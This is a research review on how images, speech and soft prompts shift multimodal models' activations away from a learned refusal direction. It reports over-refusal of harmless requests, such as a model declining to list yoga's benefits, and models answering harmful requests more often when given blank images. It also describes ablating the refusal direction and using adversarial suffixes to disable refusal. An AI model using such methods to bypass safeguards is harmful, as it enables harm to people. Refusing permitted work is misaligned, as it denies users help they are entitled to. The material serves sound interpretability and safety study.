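# How images, speech and soft prompts shift a model's activations away from refusal

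## How non-text inputs enter a model and how refusal is measured inside it

Developers train chat language models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help defrauding someone, and to help with everything else. Many of these models now accept images and speech as well as text. They often refuse less when a harmful request comes with a picture, as a recording, or with learned input vectors that don't correspond to any words. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, look for the cause by comparing activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer. If the request stays the same and only its form changes, any difference in the activations comes from the form.

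A vision-language model (VLM) takes images along with text, and an audio language model takes speech or other sound. Developers usually build both on a language backbone, a text model already trained to refuse, so these multimodal models start with refusal behaviour learned from text.

### From pixels and sound to vectors

A text model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding, in a table. A photograph has no entry in that table. VLMs get round this with two extra components: an image encoder, which converts the picture into vectors describing its parts, and a projector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors that the backbone can read. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, described a simple version called LLaVA. For an image $X_v$ the encoder $g$ gives features $Z_v = g(X_v)$, and the projector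 is a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The vectors in $H_v$ have the same dimension as word embeddings, and the backbone processes them in one sequence with the words. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), the next version, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and uses Vicuna 1.5, a descendant of Llama 2, as its backbone. Its encoder cuts a 336 × 336-pixel image into 14 × 14-pixel patches, so one image occupies 24 × 24 = 576 positions in the sequence, while a typed request may occupy twenty.

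Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the projector $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. Then they trained the projector and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images. This second stage changes the weights that produce refusals, so a VLM can refuse less than its original backbone even when it receives no image. To isolate the effect of the image, researchers have to compare text and image inputs within the same finished VLM.

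Newer models keep the same general design. In Qwen2.5-VL, the projected patch vectors are placed in the context like any other token embeddings, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one vector. In addition to these input vectors, Qwen3-VL adds features from three depths of its image encoder to the activations of the first three layers of the backbone, a technique known as DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three implementations of this technique across nine model checkpoints, including one from the Granite family. A study of such models that examines only the input vectors misses some of the image information.

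Speech enters a model the same way, after more preparation. *Au-M-ol* (2026) describes the steps for a medical speech model. Software resamples the waveform to 16 kHz and measures its energy in 80 frequency bands, using 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. Thirty seconds of sound become a grid of 80 by 3,000 numbers. The encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, turns the grid into feature vectors, and an adaptation layer serves as the projector. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with an audio encoder and an image encoder attached to one text-generating network. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes its successor, whose audio encoder produces 6.25 vectors per second, so a ten-second spoken request fills about 62 positions.

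A soft prompt skips the encoder. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, kept a language model frozen and used backpropagation to learn a short run of input vectors that made it perform a given task. If $X_e$ holds the embeddings of the user's text and $X_p$ the learned vectors, the model receives

$$X_h = [X_p; X_e]$$

in the notation of *Scaled Prompt-Tuning for Few-Shot Natural Language Generation* (2023). That paper adds a trainable scale for each learned vector, with the aim of narrowing the gap between soft prompts and ordinary embeddings. Soft prompts are useful for the study of refusal because they enter where the projector's output enters, with no picture involved. They also differ from a photograph in an important way: an optimiser chose them for an effect. A soft prompt optimised to produce compliance says little about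 what an arbitrary unfamiliar vector would do.

### The residual stream and the last token

Each position in the sequence, whether it holds a word, an image patch or a soft-prompt vector, has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at layer $l$ and position $i$ as follows, leaving out some details such as normalisation:

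$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The vector $x_i^{(1)}$ is the embedding of a word or the projector's output for an image patch. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier ones to later ones, so an image can change the reply only if later positions attend to it.

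The model predicts the first token of its reply from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. That position holds one of the few template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The token is the same whether the request is harmful or harmless, and whether it arrives as text or as an image, so differences in its activations between prompts reflect information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens. Most measurements of refusal use this position or a neighbouring one. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), for example, reads activations at the final input token across all layers of a multimodal model's backbone. Choosing a position is harder for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) extracts directions from both the end of the instruction and the end of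 the reasoning.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran them through a chat model, and averaged the activations of each group at every layer and at every template position after the instruction. The difference between the two averages is a candidate refusal direction:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

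Let $\hat{r}$ be the same vector scaled to length one. The projection of an activation $x$ onto the direction is the number $\hat{r}^\top x$, which gives the distance that $x$ reaches along it. Ablation removes that component and leaves the rest:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

Activation steering adds a multiple of the refusal direction to an activation, $x' = x + \alpha\hat{r}$, where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards refusal and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from it. Activations grow larger with depth, so projections from different layers are not directly comparable. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides each layer's difference vector by that layer's average activation length before comparing layers or models.

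The averaging step yields one candidate vector per layer and position. Using separate validation prompts, the team chose the vector whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make refusal of harmless prompts more likely than not, ablating it had to leave predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. The last condition kept them from choosing a vector that only blocks the tokens that begin a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

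"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and position reduced refusals, as measured by a list of refusal phrases, and led to unsafe answers, as judged by a separate safety classifier. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests, which were tested with another set of 100. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous.

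Arditi and colleagues also tested an equivalent edit to the weights on 159 further requests. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer according to a stated judge, rose from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B. In Llama-2 7B it rose from zero to only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, but reached 79.9% without one. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed in most models. The Llama-2 result hints that a system prompt can support refusal in ways that removing one direction does not fully undo. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description and allow that the vector might represent something like danger or harm.

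### How many directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions, meaning sets of up to five perpendicular vectors whose positive combinations all control refusal. The weakest combinations worked less well as dimensions were added. They also showed that perpendicular directions can interact, because ablating one early in the network reduced the expression of another in later layers. They still found several directions that did not disturb each other, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together removed refusal more effectively than ablating the difference in means.

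*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measured how many dimensions an intervention needs to control refusal. For refusals of harmful requests in two models, one dimension produced nearly all of the effect, and several quite different vectors worked about equally well. Five dimensions were not enough to capture refusals that came from a general instruction to decline everything. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because a model can have many directions that influence refusal while any one of them is enough to switch it on or off.

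A model's activations also differ with its reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet steering along any of them raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports something similar for refusals that cite missing knowledge and refusals that cite safety, where steering along each direction also shifts the stated reason.

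*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the concentrated representation of safety refusals to repetition in the training data. If nearly every refusal opens with the same token, training pushes activations for all harmful prompts in roughly the same direction. In experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, more varied openings were associated with a more spread-out representation that was harder to ablate.

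In a multimodal model, a fall in the projection onto one refusal direction is evidence about only one route to refusal. An image might weaken another route without changing that projection.

### Harmfulness is a separate measurement

A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because it represents the request as harmless, or because it represents the harm and complies anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish these cases in text. They noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when they deleted the template markers after the user's instruction, so they compared two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

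Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted. At the last instruction token, the activations for these requests were close to those for harmful requests the model had refused, but at the last prompt token they were close to those for harmless requests. This suggests that activations group by harmfulness at the first position and by the coming response at the second. A difference in means at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction in Llama 2 is only about 0.1, according to the group's conference slides.

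Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the blog post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* uses another test to show that the two differ in function. The test appends the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each instruction and tells the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". With a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of the post objected that "No" here is an answer and hardly a refusal, and the research team accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that convey refusal. The test's result on a harmful request supports that reading. Asked about making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction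 changes this to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have strengthened the "Certainly".

How far apart the two directions are depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found them most alike around layer 12 and widely separated from about layer 20 onwards. It found the same general structure in five model families. A study that measures both at a middle layer may therefore measure nearly the same thing twice.

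Another weakness of the harmfulness direction is that it is taken from the instruction's last token, which may be a full stop or a word. The refusal direction largely avoids this problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined 75 training runs and found that in 71 of them the instruction's last token explained the projections onto the harmfulness direction. Images could make the problem worse. LLaVA's training randomly placed the picture before or after the question, and when the picture comes last, the final position of the user's content is an image patch.

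### A shift in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the refusal direction be $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, and suppose that the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. A harmful request in text sits at $(4, 1)$. The same request with an image sits at $(1.5, 3)$. The difference between them is the modality-induced shift:

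$$\Delta = (1.5, 3) - (4, 1) = (-2.5, 2)$$

The shift's projection onto $\hat{r}$ is −2.5, so the request moves from 4 to 1.5 along the refusal direction. This is below the threshold, so the model complies. The shift's other component, 2, is perpendicular to the refusal direction and may represent only the content of the picture.

If the harmfulness direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the text request projects onto it at $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$, and the version with the image at $0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.3$. The projection onto the refusal direction falls sharply when the image is added, while the projection onto the harmfulness direction hardly changes. With other numbers both could fall, and researchers disagree about which case is typical.

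Steering by $2.5\hat{r}$ moves the image version to $(4, 3)$. This restores the refusal coordinate and keeps the visual component, which is the basic idea behind methods that correct the shift. The same steering moves a harmless request from $(0, 1)$ to $(2.5, 1)$, which is over the threshold, so the model refuses a request it should answer, an error called over-refusal.

Some papers report projections and others report cosine similarities, and the two measures can give different results. The corrected point $(4, 3)$ has the same projection as the original text request, but its cosine similarity with $\hat{r}$ is 0.8 rather than 0.97, only because the vector is longer. An image that adds a lot of visual content can therefore lower the cosine similarity without reducing the projection onto $\hat{r}$.

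### Three explanations

Projected images and speech, as well as soft prompts, may weaken refusal because they fall in regions of the embedding space that words never occupy, where training on text did not teach the model to refuse. If unfamiliar embeddings are the cause, the content of an image should matter little. A blank picture or a random vector should weaken refusal about as much as a relevant photograph at the same distance from ordinary embeddings, and moving the inputs closer to text should restore refusal.

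The suppression account places the fault deeper in the network. The model encodes the request, but the features that normally trigger refusal are weaker at the last token. The projection onto the refusal direction should then fall when the model complies and stay high when it refuses, even if the inputs are equally unfamiliar. Adding the missing component back should restore refusal.

A third possible explanation is that the image draws attention away from the harmful words. The weights that an attention head assigns across positions sum to one, so weight that goes to 576 image patches is unavailable for twenty words of text. If the heads that write to the refusal direction attend to the image instead of the harmful words, they may write less to that direction. If this explanation is right, attention should shift measurably away from the request, the shift should be larger for inputs that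 reduce refusal more, and forcing attention back onto the words should restore refusal.

In a precedent from text, Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string of characters that makes Qwen 1.8B comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The suffix reduced the expression of the refusal direction at the last token to the level of harmless prompts, while a random suffix of equal length did not. With the adversarial suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. Suppression and altered attention appeared together, probably as two stages of one process, although the finding rests on one suffix in one small model. An unfamiliar input could in principle trigger the same sequence, so evidence for one explanation does not by itself count against the others.

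### What each kind of test can establish

Behavioural tests compare refusal rates or attack success rates (ASR) across forms of the same request. Matching the requests can show that an image made a difference, and using blank or unrelated images as controls can show which property of the image mattered. These tests cannot locate the cause inside the model. A lower refusal rate also does not always mean that an attack succeeded. A vision-language model that misreads the words in a picture may give an irrelevant answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful, so the refusal rate falls while ASR stays low.

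Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to detect a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that a simple rule can extract this information from the activations, but the model's later layers may not use it. A probe can also learn a feature that is only correlated with the property. For example, if only the harmful training examples include images, the probe may learn to detect images instead of harmfulness.

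Interventions come closest to showing that a direction in a model's activations causes refusal. The model's refusals depend on the direction under the tested conditions if ablating it stops them, and the direction is sufficient for refusal if adding it makes the model refuse. Both claims need a comparison with random directions of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. Joad and colleagues ran these controls but still describe their interventions as tests of relevance rather than proof of causal mediation.

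Restoring refusals by steering is weak evidence about why the model failed to refuse, because pushing hard along the refusal direction can produce a refusal whichever of the three explanations is right. A better test changes only the suspected cause. For example, researchers could redirect attention from the image to the words and leave everything else alone. If the refusal projection and the refusals both recovered, that would be evidence for the attention explanation that steering alone could not provide.

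## Refusal rates when the request stays fixed and the image changes

To measure how an image affects refusal, researchers have to keep the harmful request in the text, word for word, and change only the image. Many comparisons change both. For example, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, cite a 28.36% rise in attack success on LLaVA-1.5-13B when the harmful content is in a picture instead of the text. In that kind of test, the text refers only to "this product", and the picture shows what the product is. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object that the model may comply because of the new wording. They add that a picture conveys some harms, such as fraud, too vaguely for the model to recognise them.

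### Five versions of the same input

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on three VLMs built on Vicuna. Each model received a harmful request in five conditions: with its original image, with a blank image, with Gaussian noise added to the original image, with a caption in place of the image, and with neither image nor caption.

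The requests came from two datasets. VLSafe pairs 1,110 malicious requests with harmless photographs that the model doesn't need in order to answer. JailbreakLLMs contains prompts that people wrote to get around a model's refusals, and the team matched 330 of these with related photographs. The table gives the percentage of replies that another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged unsafe.

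| Model | Dataset | Original image | Blank image | Noise | Caption | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSafe | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLSafe | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V | VLSafe | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 | 5.32 | 4.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakLLMs | 21.52 | 23.94 | 25.76 | 4.85 | 12.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | JailbreakLLMs | 12.42 | 16.29 | 14.77 | 1.82 | 3.03 |
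| ShareGPT4V | JailbreakLLMs | 19.32 | 23.86 | 24.24 | 8.33 | 10.23 |

On VLSafe, adding a blank image raised the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from about 2% to 57%, and using the original photograph instead raised it by less than five more percentage points. In the 13B model, the blank image raised the rate more than the photograph did. Replacing the photograph with a written description left the rate close to that of the request alone, so extra context is not the cause.

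The effect was much smaller on the jailbreak prompts, where the blank image raised the unsafe rate by 11 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Captions lowered the unsafe rate on these prompts, so the increase is 19 points when measured against the caption condition. Liu and colleagues treated a safe reply as equivalent to a refusal, so the judge may have counted some confused but harmless replies as unsafe. They then used the difference between text-only and blank-image activations in a steering method called CMRM.

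### The effect of a blank image in other models

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, included the original backbone in a similar comparison, which separates the effect of multimodal training from the effect of the image. Their dataset, HADES, has 750 harmful instructions about violence, financial crime, privacy, self-harm and animal abuse. They gave these to each backbone before any training on images, and then to the finished VLM as text alone, with a blank image, and with a photograph of the harmful subject. A classifier called Beaver-dam-7B judged the answers. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

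| Model | Original backbone | Text alone | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, all weights trained | 28.93 | 26.13 | 54.13 | 68.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5, light fine-tuning | 28.93 | 26.67 | 51.73 | 62.80 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.13 | 8.67 | 34.00 | 43.87 |
| MiniGPT-4, frozen backbone | 0.13 | 2.80 | 8.80 | 23.47 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.50 | 0.00 | 23.33 | 30.67 |
| GPT-4V | 1.07 | 4.80 | 3.87 | 7.20 |

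LLaVA-1.5 was slightly safer on text than its backbone, so multimodal training had not erased its ability to refuse. Adding a blank image doubled its attack success rate. In MiniGPT-4, whose developers left the backbone's weights unchanged, a blank image still raised the rate from 2.80% to 8.80%, so changes to the backbone during training cannot fully explain the effect. Those changes probably matter in MiniGPT-v2, which was less safe than its backbone even on text alone. GPT-4V was an exception, as its rate was slightly lower with a blank image.

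Wei and colleagues also report that a blank image raises jailbreak success by 28.13% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES. They give no base rates with this figure, but the 28.13% is almost certainly a rise in percentage points, because Li and colleagues found a difference of 28.00 points for LLaVA-1.5.

Harmful content adds to the effect of the blank image. In all six models, the attack success rate was 3 to 15 points higher with the harmful photograph than with the blank one. Wei and colleagues covered generated images with noise at four strengths, and attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose as more of the harmful picture became visible. They also ranked five images for each request by how closely each image matched the request's text. The closer matches led to more harmful answers, even though every rank contained the same requests.

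### When a blank image makes a model refuse more

In newer models the effect can be reversed. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models, available only through a company's servers, and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. They sent each model the same text with and without a blank white image. Every prompt in an image condition came with the same file, so the image could not carry information about any particular request.

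The researchers mostly used 100 neutral, 100 borderline and 100 harmful prompts. The neutral prompts came from AlpacaEval, a general test of chat models. The borderline prompts, which sound harmful but are not, and the harmful prompts came from two matched parts of OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. GPT-5 mini judged the replies, using separate criteria for refusal and harm. Some models answered the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, so the researchers collected both conditions in a single run and compared them prompt by prompt.

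The first two result columns below give the percentage of harmless requests refused, and the last gives attack success on harmful requests. Each cell shows the result without an image, then with the blank canvas. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Model | Neutral, refused | Borderline, refused | Harmful, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (hosted) | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
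| GPT-4o mini (hosted) | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (hosted) | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (hosted) | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | – | 72 → 80 | 2 → 2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 4 → 13 | – |
| Pixtral-12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
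| LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

Three of the four hosted models became much stricter on borderline requests, but two of those three did not change on neutral ones. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports in its discussion that four hosted models became stricter, but its results show almost no effect of the canvas on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first 100 borderline prompts covered only deception and harassment, so the team repeated the test with 300 prompts across ten topics. Refusal rates rose by 52 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 in GPT-4o mini, slightly more than in the first test. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite they rose by 35 points, up from 23.

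The stricter models also gave fewer harmful answers, but the drop was large only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two gave five or six fewer out of 100.

Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter by about 30 points in three separate runs. Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B became more compliant with harmful requests, by 33 and 39 points respectively. The other four showed no change in borderline refusals that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

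The contrast between Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral-12B is less direct than it looks, because their large changes came from different kinds of request. Qwen3-VL-8B already rarely answered the harmful requests, and Pixtral-12B already rarely refused the borderline ones. Qwen3-VL-8B answered more often on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and there the canvas cut attack success on it from 17% to 7%, so the two models do differ in direction. The direction may also depend on how the requests are worded. When the researchers disguised the same requests as code, attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 63% to 73%, a change just short of statistical significance.

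### What about the image matters

Zhang and colleagues repeated the borderline test with a line drawing of a rabbit. The drawing raised refusal in the same three hosted models, so the effect does not require a blank image. In some models, the strength of the effect varies with the image. A black canvas raised refusal 22 points more than a white one in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while colour, size and content made little difference in GPT-4o mini.

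Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often when the image was larger. Larger images also add more tokens to the sequence, so the team tested whether length alone caused the increase by padding the text with a harmless sentence until the padding took up about as many tokens as the image. The model refused 54% of borderline requests without padding and the same share with roughly 2,300 tokens of added text. When a blank image added that many tokens instead, it refused 86%.

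Another control tested whether the model was reacting to words about an image. The researchers added a system message that mentioned images and was true whether or not one was attached. With this message in both conditions, attaching the canvas still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 59% to 79%, and no prompt switched from refusal to compliance.

Telling the three stricter hosted models to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the effect. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals from 14% with the canvas alone to 47%. In a separate run without any attachment, Gemini refused 14% of requests with no system message, 24% when the system message told it to respond to the text, and 40% when the message also described any attached file as an irrelevant placeholder. A cue in the text can therefore have much the same effect in one model as an image has in another.

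### Filters around hosted models

A company that hosts a model may also filter requests and replies, and it may check requests with images differently. Zhang and colleagues added no safety filter of their own, but they could not inspect or switch off the companies' systems. They also counted empty responses as refusals, so if a filter blocked a request and returned nothing, they would have counted that as a refusal by the model.

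To measure the effect of hosting, the researchers ran Gemma 3 12B both on Amazon's commercial service and on their own machines. The blank canvas raised refusal from 6% to 13% on the service and from 5% to 12% on their machines. Hosting apparently made little difference for this model, but the model responds only slightly to images, and the result is weak evidence about the systems around Claude or GPT-4o mini. Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence that refusal can rise without a filter, because it became much stricter on the researchers' own machines, where no filter was present. It is unknown how much of the 51-point rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from the model itself.

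The same problem affects the older result for Gemini Pro Vision, which had an attack success rate of 0% on text in all five categories and 23.33% with a blank image. The image might have weakened the model's refusal, or a strict filter might have applied only to text.

Researchers who study activations avoid this confound by working with open models. Liu et al., Zou et al. and Wei et al. all analysed LLaVA-1.5, in which a blank image weakens refusal. Their explanations may not apply to Qwen3-VL-8B.

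### One refusal rate, several possible causes

A blank image is enough to weaken refusal in LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B, so the image does not need harmful content to have this effect. Qwen3-VL-8B instead becomes stricter, which is hard to explain if images simply switch off safety training.

Refusal rates do not show what changes inside the models. Unfamiliar embeddings, suppressed safety features and altered attention could each produce the rise in harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5. The stricter models might have learned during training that requests with images tend to be riskier, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this from outside the models. Comparing successive Qwen models does not identify the cause either, because their developers changed the image encoder, the training data and the safety training together.

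The refusal rate can also stay stable when a model changes internally. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) describes five VLMs that, even without images, gave harmless answers less than 15% of the time on average in five categories of a safety benchmark. An image that further weakened their refusal mechanism would barely lower that rate.

A model can also refuse for the wrong reason. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) drew coloured circles on pictures of household scenes without changing the hazards in them. Zhang and colleagues report a refusal rate of 73.1% with a red circle and 41.8% with a white circle in the same place. Hinojosa and colleagues therefore score separately whether a model declines a dangerous instruction and whether it names the actual danger. A model that refuses because of an imagined hazard passes only the first test.

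A model that refuses may still be using the image. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three VLMs ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. The instruction made all three abstain more often on the same images and questions. They then corrupted the images and measured the change in the model's score for the first token of its original reply. The score remained sensitive to the image even when the model abstained. They conclude that the visual evidence survives inside the model, but the measurement supports a narrower claim, because an image can affect the score of a word such as "Sorry" even if the model hasn't worked out the correct answer.

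## Where images move activations relative to the refusal direction

A blank picture makes LLaVA-1.5 answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and makes Qwen3-VL-8B refuse harmless ones. If the refusal direction governs both behaviours, an image should move LLaVA's activations away from refusal and Qwen's towards it. Researchers check this by computing a refusal direction from text alone and measuring where inputs with images fall along it. In LLaVA and several other models, images move harmful requests away from refusal, but a study of newer models found that images fell on the refusal side whether or not they showed anything harmful. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the teams compared images with different baselines.

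### Pictures paired with their captions

Zou and colleagues built two matching datasets of harmful and harmless requests, one with a related picture for each request and one with a caption in place of the picture. A VLM wrote the captions using both the picture and the request, so that they would describe the relevant parts of the picture. The two versions of a request carried similar information. The team recorded the residual stream at the last token in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B.

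They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using only the captioned versions. On held-out captioned requests, the probes reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. On the picture versions, accuracy fell to about 60%, mostly because the probes labelled about 70% of the harmful requests "safe". They correctly labelled about 95% of the harmless requests "safe".

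That label doesn't show that the model represents the request as safe. In a two-dimensional plot of layer 15, the activations for pictures and captions formed separate clouds. A probe trained on one cloud has to extrapolate to the other, where its training data didn't determine the position of its boundary.

Zou and colleagues' other measurement avoids this problem because it compares directions. They subtracted the average activation of harmful text from that of harmless text at each layer $l$:

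$$s^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless text}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful text}}$$

Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction by subtracting the same two averages in the opposite order, so $s$ points away from refusal. The modality-induced shift $m$ is the average activation with pictures minus the average with captions. A positive cosine between $m$ and $s$ means pictures push activations away from refusal.

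When the team split the harmful requests by outcome, the cosine was above 0.7 where the picture version got past the model's refusal and below 0.2 where the model still refused. A blank image also gave a positive cosine, so some of the movement doesn't depend on what the picture shows. A cosine of 0.7 is very high in a space of 4,096 dimensions. It means that about half of the shift's squared length lies along a single line ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), compared with 4% at a cosine of 0.2.

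Zou and colleagues describe this as a positive correlation between the shift and the attack success rate (ASR). The correlation is based on four groups of requests, two of which have rates of 100% and 0% because the team sorted them by outcome. The team also measured activations at the position from which the model computes the first token of its reply, so if the model is about to comply, the activation there should look compliant whatever the reason. Successful attacks and movement towards the harmless side occurred together, but the comparison can't show that the movement caused the success.

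It is also unclear whether $s$ tracks how dangerous a request seems or how ready the model is to refuse. Zou and colleagues added a defensive text prompt telling the model to examine the image and the request carefully. This shifted activations towards refusal in most layers, for harmless inputs as well as harmful ones. A warning doesn't make a harmless request more dangerous, so readiness to refuse seems the better description.

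Their behavioural results only partly fit the account. On MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests in 13 categories, computer-generated pictures of the subject lowered ASR in three of five models compared with text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ASR fell from 49.2% to 45.4% with these pictures but rose to 69.3% with pictures of written words. These averages combine very different results across categories. With generated pictures, ASR rose from 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity but fell from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware. If images generally pushed activations away from refusal, ASR would not be expected to fall. Measuring cosines separately for each kind of picture and each category could show whether the shift in activations matches these differences in ASR.

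### When the image stays and the wording changes

A caption can also add a harmful word such as "bomb" to a text that otherwise mentions only "this product". Part of the shift that Zou and colleagues measured may occur because the picture version lacks that word.

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) kept the same unsafe image and underlying intent and changed only the wording of the text. One version stated the harm openly and the other sounded innocent. They plotted activations from Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B on two axes, one for refusal and one for the rest of the meaning. The activations for the two versions were close together on the meaning axis but clearly apart on the refusal axis.

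In these models, harm stated in words moves activations towards refusal much more than harm shown only in a picture. The text and picture versions both included an image, so its presence cannot explain the gap. Behaviour also differed in a pilot test, where 98.3% of replies were safe when the harmful cue was in the text, against 53.3% when it was in the picture.

The captioned baseline therefore mixes the effect of adding an image with the effect of moving the harm out of the text. The blank-image measurement is less affected by this problem because Zou and colleagues added a blank image to the text-only harmful requests.

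### Refusal words in later layers

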